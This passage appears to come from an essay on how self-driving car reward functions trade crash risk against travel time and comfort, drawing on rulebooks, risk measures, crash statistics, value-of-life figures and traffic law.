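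Priorities are most useful when safety conflicts with something much less important, such as comfort. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) describes a toy car that learns from a driver who hits pedestrians in 18% of cases. One constraint caps acceleration, including braking, and another keeps the car away from pedestrians. The car can't always satisfy both, since it may have to brake hard for someone who steps out late. It collided in 31% of cases with only the acceleration cap and in 14% with both constraints at the same level. With pedestrian safety ranked first, it never collided, and only comfort was sacrificed.

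### Rulebooks

Real driving involves far more than two rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for ranking many of them. The company nuTonomy used this system in its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it. A speed rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harm can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The system forbids no outcome outright, because a car may face a situation in which every option is bad.

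A rulebook then ranks the rules, though two rules can have equal rank and the designer can leave a pair unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. For example, a rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing a double line, so the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle. When no two rules are tied or left unranked, this is the lexicographic order again.

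The ranking can have uncomfortable results. In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car moving at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop at the braking force allowed. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving against the traffic there, at a higher impact speed. Under that ranking, the planner would choose a collision that was the other party's fault, however fast, over even a slow one that was the car's own fault.

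Priority orders can still need weights between rules of equal rank. Censi and colleagues let a designer merge two such rules into a weighted sum. They did this for a lane change near an intersection, where one rule penalised changing lanes too close to the intersection and the other penalised sharp turning. The relative weight of the two rules changed the path the planner chose. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. With an average of roughly 17 rules per group, the car would still have to settle conflicts within groups.

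They put human safety at the top of their illustrative ranking, and progress and comfort at the bottom. They consider almost everything in between open for discussion, and argue that regulators rather than engineers should settle the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

### Four ways to pass a pedestrian

The original rulebook ranks outcomes that are already known. A planner has to choose before it knows whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, adds two things to each rule: a risk measure, which turns a range of possible violations into one number, and a threshold, below which the risk counts as zero:

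risk-aware violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

In the worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. It can keep its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake hard to a stop, or keep its speed and move one metre sideways. With probability 0.1%, a pedestrian steps out whatever the car does. With probability 0.9%, a pedestrian crosses if the car slows at all, taking this as an invitation. With probability 1%, a pedestrian crosses only if the car brakes hard.

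The highest-ranked rule covers collisions with pedestrians and measures a violation by the square of the impact speed. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and comfort, which are unranked against each other. Braking to a stop and moving over both avoid any collision, so their risk under the top rule is zero on every measure. The other two options compare like this:

| | Keep speed | Slow gently |
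|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pedestrian steps out | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Violation if one does | 225 | 175 |
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| Value at risk, 99.9% level | 0 | 175 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% level | 22.5 | 175 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99.9% level | 225 | 175 |

The expected value multiplies each violation by its probability and adds the results, while the worst case ignores probability. Value at risk at the 99.9% level is the smallest number that the violation has at least a 99.9% chance of not exceeding. It doesn't reflect how bad the worst 0.1% of cases are. Conditional value at risk is the average violation in those cases.

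The risk measures give different results for slowing down. Its expected risk is nearly eight times that of keeping speed, because it makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to cross. Its worst case is less severe, because any impact is slower. Measured by conditional value at risk, slowing down is riskier than keeping speed at the 99% level but safer at the 99.9% level.

The final choice also depends on the threshold. With value at risk at 99.9% and a threshold of zero, the car keeps its speed. Wongpiromsarn notes that this requirement is equivalent to capping the collision probability at 0.001. Under any stricter cap, the car must stop or move over, depending on whether the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre. Under the worst-case measure, the car slows gently if the threshold is at least 175 but below 225 and the lane rule doesn't tolerate that deviation. A designer who sets the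 threshold in this range accepts hitting a pedestrian at 48 km/h but not at 54 km/h.

The cap of 0.001 still trades crash risk for comfort, because it allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone at 54 km/h to avoid a hard stop or a swerve. A car that passed ten such groups a day and kept its speed each time would hit a pedestrian about once every 100 days. The example's probabilities are illustrative, and real pedestrians step out less often, but the calculation shows why a limit per encounter has to be very small.

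The collision rule contains a second exchange rate, between the probability of an impact and its speed. Because the designer chose to square the speed, a 0.1% chance of an impact at 15 m/s counts the same, by expected value, as a 0.9% chance at 5 m/s. Ranking the collision rule first doesn't remove this exchange rate.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no path is best under every measure, and cites research in which people disagreed about the best way to drive. With the formalism, an investigator can explain each choice the car made. If another path would do better on one rule than the chosen path, the chosen path must do better in some possible situation on a rule that is not lower in priority, and the investigator can look up which rule that was. The formalism is harder to use in training. Existing methods for computing the best policy work only with expected values and with rules that add up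 over a trip, so the most immediate use is to compare a few candidate paths from other planners.

### Leaving the choice until after training

Designers can also train many policies without setting a weight or a limit in advance. They score each policy on every objective and discard any that another policy beats on all of them. The remaining policies form the Pareto front, the set of best compromises, where choosing a policy that does better on one objective means accepting a worse result on another.

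The results from Li and colleagues can serve as an example, although they compare different methods rather than one method with different settings. In normal traffic, six of the nine systems in their main comparison were both slower and more often in violation than some other system. That includes the one trained with a Lagrange multiplier. Three remain:

| System | Average speed | Violations |
|---|---|---|
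| Filter based on a linear estimate of danger | 8.9 m/s | 22.5% |
| Filter that corrects an action in several steps | 8.7 m/s | 11.5% |
| Li and colleagues' best version | 7.3 m/s | 4.5% |

Discarding the other six requires no judgement about how bad a crash is, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation in the results. Choosing among the remaining three does require that judgement. Going from the top row to the middle one lowers the violation rate by 11 percentage points and speed by 0.2 m/s. Going from the middle row to the bottom one lowers the violation rate by another 7 points but speed by 1.4 m/s, which is about 11 times as much speed lost per point. The front shows these trade-offs before anyone has to choose, but someone still has to decide which are worth making, because a car on the road has to follow some policy.

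*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* traces such a front by training with different caps on the multiplier. However, some compromises may not be best under any set of weights. Suppose a third way of driving the 500-metre trip crashes on 0.5% of trips and averages 40.8 points before any crash penalty. It beats the cautious car only if the penalty is below 160, and the hurried car only if the penalty is above 198, so it is not the best of the three at any penalty. It would be the best under a crash limit of 0.5%, unless the policy may switch at random between cautious and hurried driving, which would score slightly higher at the same risk.

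### A limit or a single price

The best argument for a limit is that it directly constrains the crash probability, which is what people want to control. Under a fixed crash penalty, doubling the time penalty for the 500-metre trip raised the accepted crash probability from 3.3% to 7%. Under a limit of 0.1%, the same change raises the multiplier from 179 to 383, but the crash probability stays at 0.1%. A regulator can check such a limit by counting crashes, without seeing the reward or knowing what a point is worth.

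The argument for a single utility, which values every outcome on one scale, is that it makes choices consistent. Knox and colleagues describe a utility as a score for each trip, with policies ranked by their average score. A risk limit instead divides policies into permitted and forbidden ones. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of a crash, a trip with a 0.0999% chance is acceptable even if it saves only one second, while a trip with a 0.1001% chance is forbidden even if it saves an hour.

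The jump can even make better information look harmful. Suppose a car may take no decision with a crash risk above 0.1%. At a blind corner, there is a 10% chance that someone is hidden, and if someone is, driving on carries a 1% crash risk. The overall risk is 0.1%, so the car drives on every time. With a sensor that detects the hidden person, the car has to wait in one case out of ten, because the 1% risk in those cases exceeds the limit. Measured by progress within the limit, the car with the sensor is worse, although it no longer endangers anyone at this corner. If the car instead maximized a single expected utility, free information couldn't lower the expected value of its best choice.

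Separate limits also give the same crash different weights. If the multiplier is 179 at one kind of junction and 383 at another, slightly loosening the limit at the second and tightening it equally at the first would save time without adding crashes, as long as the car passes both equally often. A single crash weight for both would make that adjustment automatically.

These objections are strong against limits on individual decisions but much weaker against a single limit on all of a car's driving. An overall limit has a single multiplier that penalizes every crash equally, so the car makes the same choices as one given a crash penalty of that size. It can use the sensor without losing progress, since it can take the risk it saves at the corner wherever that gains the most time. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether people should set the penalty for a crash or the allowed number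 of crashes. A crash count is easier to audit, but someone still has to decide how large it may be. The finished policy has to be tested against the limit, since Tetteh and Fleming's cars ended training above theirs on two of three settings.

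## Setting the rate from human risk, money and law

A designer needs a basis for choosing a crash penalty or a crash limit. The obvious sources are the crash rates people already live with, the money governments spend to prevent deaths, past decisions about speed, and the law. None of them provides a complete reward function. The money values come closest, and they imply a crash penalty thousands of times larger than the published rewards use.

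### How often people crash

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, cites 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A driving reward penalises a single car for the crashes it is in, so it should be compared with the vehicle rate, which is equivalent to one crash per 490,000 km for the average driver.

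The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimates in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If half go unreported, the average driver crashes about once per 240,000 km, and the illustrative target of one crash per 100,000 km would allow more than twice as many crashes as average human driving. The correction for unreported crashes is uncertain. Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share of property-damage crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and attributes both figures to the same federal study.

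Deaths are much rarer. *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, or one per 146 million km. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first six months, but that figure comes from a separate series.

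Human crash rates differ widely between roads, so a designer needs the rate for the roads where the car will drive rather than a national average. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets of San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

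Waymo tries to match its comparison in this way. Its figures for human drivers come from the cities where it operates, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The distances in the last two columns are calculated.

| Crash outcome | Human, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human km per crash | Waymo km per crash |
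|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 430,000 | 2.4 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 1.0 million | 5.5 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 7.7 million | about 150 million |

The last distance is based on only about three crashes. Deaths alone are still too rare to compare, since the national average rate would mean about three deaths in 271 million miles.

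These are a company's figures about its own cars, but the method comes from peer-reviewed work, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. IIHS independently reached a similar result. It reviewed 736 public-road crashes of automated cars and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

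### Why the human average is only a bound

People drive at these crash rates, so most of them presumably think driving is worth the risk. The crash rate at which they would be indifferent between driving and staying at home is therefore higher, but we don't know how much higher. Their choice to drive also doesn't show that they would accept an extra crash to save time when a safer way of driving is available.

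Drunk and distracted drivers and old cars also raise the average, though hardly anyone would defend the risk they add. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that is safer than the average human driver only because it has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same car would be even safer with a person driving it, so a comparison with the average would hide the harm that the software does.

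People disagree widely about how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car should be. Koopman and Widen say that a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves popularised the idea of deploying cars that are 10% safer. They also cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but a broadly acceptable goal would be a hundred times as safe. Applied to the US death rate, these targets range from one death per 100 million miles to one per nine billion. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) rejects the comparison with drivers and points out that they die at ten times the rate of public transit riders. Waymo doesn't claim that its crash data show how safe is safe enough.

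A crash rate also doesn't set an exchange rate between crash risk and travel time. It specifies how many crashes to allow in total, but not whether a car at a particular junction should wait two seconds. A risk limit would imply an exchange rate for that wait, but the rate would vary.

### A trip in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring the reward in money, as the change in expected net profit that a trip causes, summed over everyone it affects. The designer could then add up the terms without choosing weights. Fuel already has a market price. For other terms, the designer would need to estimate what people would pay, and Knox and colleagues found some of these estimates easier to get than they had expected.

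The most important figure is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which matches the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) value for 2024. This value applies to small risks spread over many people, not to the rescue of a particular person. Knox and colleagues quoted the 2020 value, $11.6 million, and USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025.

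USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for infrastructure grant applicants, uses the 2024 value together with $21.80 for an hour of a person's time and an average of 1.52 people per vehicle. Delaying an average vehicle by an hour therefore costs $33.14. The calculations below use only these 2024 values, because mixing years would distort the ratio between the values of life and time.

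The presentation's example shows that governments already make this kind of comparison. In it, a bridge or underpass replaces a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. Each year, the time savings are worth $403,155 and the prevented deaths $9.59 million.

In a hypothetical example, a 10-km city trip takes 20 minutes. Being at the destination is worth $30 to the people in the car, running the car costs $3, and the risk of a death per mile is the US average.

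| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Arriving (assumed) | +$30.00 |
| 20 minutes of travel time | −$11.05 |
| Running the car (assumed) | −$3.00 |
| Average risk of a death | −$0.94 |
| Total | $15.01 |

Driving the same route in 18 minutes saves two minutes, worth $1.10. The faster trip has the higher expected value if it adds less than a 1-in-12.4-million risk of a death. The average risk for the whole trip is 1 in 14.6 million, so even with official values, saving two minutes can justify more than doubling that risk. Counting injuries and damage would make the rate stricter.

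Comparing driving with staying parked allows even more risk. Driving is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than one death in about 860,000 trips, or one per 8.6 million km, which is 17 times the average US death rate. The indifference point of a reward with defensible prices can therefore be much less safe than human driving. The car stays safe because of the price the reward puts on small risks during the trip.

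Comfort can be given a dollar value too. If a passenger would pay 50 cents to avoid a hard stop, the car should still brake hard whenever that lowers the risk of a death by more than one in 27 million. But the 50 cents is an assumption, and Knox and colleagues see no easy way to measure such amounts. Passengers could rate each ride, though ratings are biased and asking for them is a nuisance. Repeat use of the service may be better evidence.

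### A fatal crash in hours of delay

Dividing $13.7 million by $33.14 gives 413,000 hours, so one death costs as much as delaying an average car for 47 years. The equivalent in one person's time is 628,000 hours, slightly more than the 580,000 hours from the 2020 value at an assumed $20 an hour. The result depends on the kind of trip. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists a federal value of $28.20 an hour for personal travel between cities, which lowers the 628,000 hours to 486,000.

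Most crashes kill nobody, so a designer can't charge this amount for every collision. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of a statistical life. The last two columns apply those fractions to the 2024 values.

| Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value | Equivalent delay to an average car |
|---|---|---|---|
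| Minor | 0.003 | $41,100 | 52 days |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $644,000 | 2.2 years |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.4 million | 5 years |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.6 million | 13 years |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.1 million | 28 years |
| Fatal | 1 | $13.7 million | 47 years |

These amounts leave out medical bills, lost work and repairs, which FMCSA adds separately. It puts the full cost of an average truck or bus crash, in 2023 dollars, at about $49,000 if nobody is hurt, $331,000 if someone is injured and $15.2 million if someone dies. The totals don't carry over to cars, but they show how much crash costs vary with severity, which a flat penalty for all collisions doesn't reflect.

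Counting only deaths still gives a minimum cost for the average car crash. The 2025 death rate and the 2022 crash rate together imply about one death per 170 police-reported crashes. Deaths therefore add $79,000 to the cost of an average crash, which is equivalent to 2,400 hours of delay. In the published rewards that count time, a collision was equivalent to 200 seconds of delay at the intersection and 39 minutes under LeTS-Drive at its usual speed. The minimum is about 43,000 times the first figure and 3,700 times the second.

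Part of that gap comes from what simulators count as a collision. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo must report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers would report few such scrapes to the police. But even if nine in ten simulated collisions did no harm, the average would still be 240 hours.

LeTS-Drive's penalty for a collision rises with speed and is equivalent to 54 hours of travel time at 50 km/h. That penalty would be large enough to account for the deaths only if fewer than one in 7,700 pedestrians hit at that speed died.

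Saving ten seconds on the invented 500-metre trip is worth 9 cents. If a crash costs at least $79,000, that saving justifies at most one extra crash in 860,000 trips, compared with one in 30 under the original reward.

To use these prices, a designer needs a model that estimates the probable injuries in a simulated collision from the impact speed and who or what the car hits. An error in that model could matter more than the choice between $13.7 million and $14.2 million. A reward that adds $30 for arriving and subtracts $13.7 million for a death would also have the variance problem described earlier, so it may be better suited to scoring than to training.

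### What speed limits reveal

Another way to find a rate is to look at a decision that traded lives for time. In 1987 the US government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) used states and roads where the limit didn't change as a comparison, and estimated that the higher limit raised speeds by about 4% and death rates by roughly 35%. That meant about 125,000 hours saved for each extra death, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average hourly wage. A state that accepted this exchange presumably valued a life at no more than that amount.

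The 125,000 hours are a fifth to a third of what current USDOT values imply. If the estimate is right, the states that raised their speed limits accepted far more risk for each hour saved than they would have by using those values.

There are good reasons not to copy their rate into a reward. The method assumes that legislators knew roughly how many people would die. It also depends on counting the right deaths, and the states may not have traded lives for time at all. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, had argued that the higher limit lowered statewide death rates by drawing traffic away from more dangerous roads and freeing police for other work.

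By contrast, van Benthem (2015) later estimated in *What Is the Optimal Speed Limit on Freeways?* that the costs of higher limits to society, including pollution, were two to seven times the benefits, although many individual drivers gained. Drivers' preferences can therefore be a bad guide to how a car should treat everyone else.

### What the law fixes

According to Koopman and Widen, the 2017 rules from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving make licensing unjustifiable unless a system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission called this a positive balance of risks and accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain. The rule requires the ratio of automated to human harm to be below 1. It doesn't specify how far below, which human drivers and roads to compare with, or how many injuries count as much as a death.

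Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. The government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the benchmark. The Act doesn't specify a crash rate, and setting one would be hard. Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but it can't express that model as a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

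UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, sets numerical standards for how a system reacts to danger. The system must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid any collision that a model driver would have avoided by starting to brake 0.75 seconds after noticing the danger and braking at up to 0.774 g. This test applies to individual emergencies and doesn't limit how often a car may get into them or specify how much time it should give up to avoid them. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

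Regulators also use more general tests. According to Koopman and Widen, the US and EU criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the main UK criterion is risk that is as low as reasonably practicable. Neither includes a number, so anyone applying them has to judge how much cost or delay would be reasonable to prevent a crash, which means setting an exchange rate between crash risk and cost or delay.

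The law is much stricter about individual acts. Suppose a car can save 30 seconds, worth 28 cents, by running a red light at an empty junction. The dollar reward would favour running the light if the added risk of a death is below one in 50 million. But if the car then kills someone, a good overall record is no defence to negligence, just as having saved many lives doesn't excuse a person for killing someone. Koopman and Widen conclude that automated cars should obey traffic laws, and that companies that find a law too restrictive should lobby to change it.

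Adding the fine to the reward wouldn't solve this. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking a law include fines, hours lost in court and possibly prison, which have no obvious conversion between them, and that these penalties don't account for harm to others. A rule that the car can't trade against other goals fits the law better than a penalty in the reward.

### Pedestrians, incomes and disagreement

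A sum in dollars doesn't show who gains and who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. At $13.7 million a life, that is a net benefit of $12.3 billion, but the pedestrians took on more risk and got nothing for it. A European Commission ethics report from 2020 recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, and the Law Commission's 2022 report in Britain recommends avoiding such shifts of risk onto vulnerable groups.

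A designer can keep the dollar reward and add that condition for each group if there are enough data to check it. Waymo comes fairly close to having enough. Its cars have been in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and in 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which matters here because a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause rear-end crashes that are blamed on the driver behind.

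The German commission went further and rejected offsetting one life against another in an unavoidable crash, though it left some room for reducing the number of people hurt. The dollar reward does offset lives, since two deaths cost twice as much as one. For now, Koopman and Widen suggest a simple constraint under which, once harm to someone is likely, the car may try to reduce it but may not steer into anyone who wasn't already in danger. They concede that this probably isn't optimal by a utilitarian count, but nobody agrees on what would be.

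Another objection is that willingness to pay depends on income. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* sets the value of time as a percentage of hourly income, and the department also raises its value of a statistical life as real incomes grow. If both values rise in proportion, the exchange rate between crash risk and time stays the same, but it changes if a designer adjusts only one. For a passenger whose time is worth $100 an hour, the standard value of a life equals 137,000 hours instead of 628,000. A car carrying that passenger could take 4.6 times as much risk to save a minute, and people on the pavement would bear part of that risk. Using one value of life and one value of time for everybody avoids this.

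People also disagree about what good driving is. Knox and colleagues suggest accounting for differences between regions and groups by either writing several rewards or giving one network the context as an input. That seems reasonable for comfort, because the passenger both chooses the ride and experiences it. It is harder to defend for the penalty for hitting someone else. A passenger in a hurry could reasonably pay more for a faster route, but shouldn't be able to lower the value the reward places on a cyclist's life.

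### Halfway is not half as good

The last difficulty is measuring what the car gains by driving. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress as the share of the route completed, so that it adds up to 1 over a whole trip. They compare a service that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes.

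The dollar reward distinguishes the two services if it counts the $30 only when the passenger arrives. The service that always stops halfway then loses about $7.50 per trip in time, running costs and risk, while the one that cancels half its trips gains about $7.50 on average.

Rewarding the car only on arrival also ignores that some stopping points are more useful than others. Knox and colleagues suspect that a drop-off is worth least when it is far from both the start and the destination. Its value also depends on the errand, since a passenger who needs urgent medicine loses much more by not arriving than one who wants a snack. The car usually won't have this information, but it could use a rough estimate, and passengers could choose to mark a trip as important. A larger reward for arriving would also lead the car to accept more risk before choosing not to go at all, so the penalty for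 harm to others should stay fixed and the safety limits should still apply.

### What a designer would have to publish

An outsider could check the rate in a reward if the designer published these items:

- The full reward formula with its units and weights, the length of a time step, the discount factor, the time limit and every condition that ends an episode. Any clipping or rescaling belongs here too.
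- The value of a death, of each level of injury and of an hour of travel, with the currency and base year, and the number of people assumed to be in the car.
- The value of arriving, of stopping partway and of not setting out, with the evidence for each, and the same for comfort.
- The model that converts a simulated impact into injuries, including how it treats pedestrians and cyclists.
- The crash probability that the reward accepts for one second saved, for one hard stop avoided and for making the trip at all, both with and without discounting.
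- The traffic laws and risk limits that the car may not trade against anything, and the situations in which it may break them.
- The human benchmark, with its roads, vehicles, drivers and correction for unreported crashes.
- The finished policy's crashes and distance driven, by severity and by who was hurt, whoever was at fault.
- Who chose the values, and whether anyone outside the car had a say.
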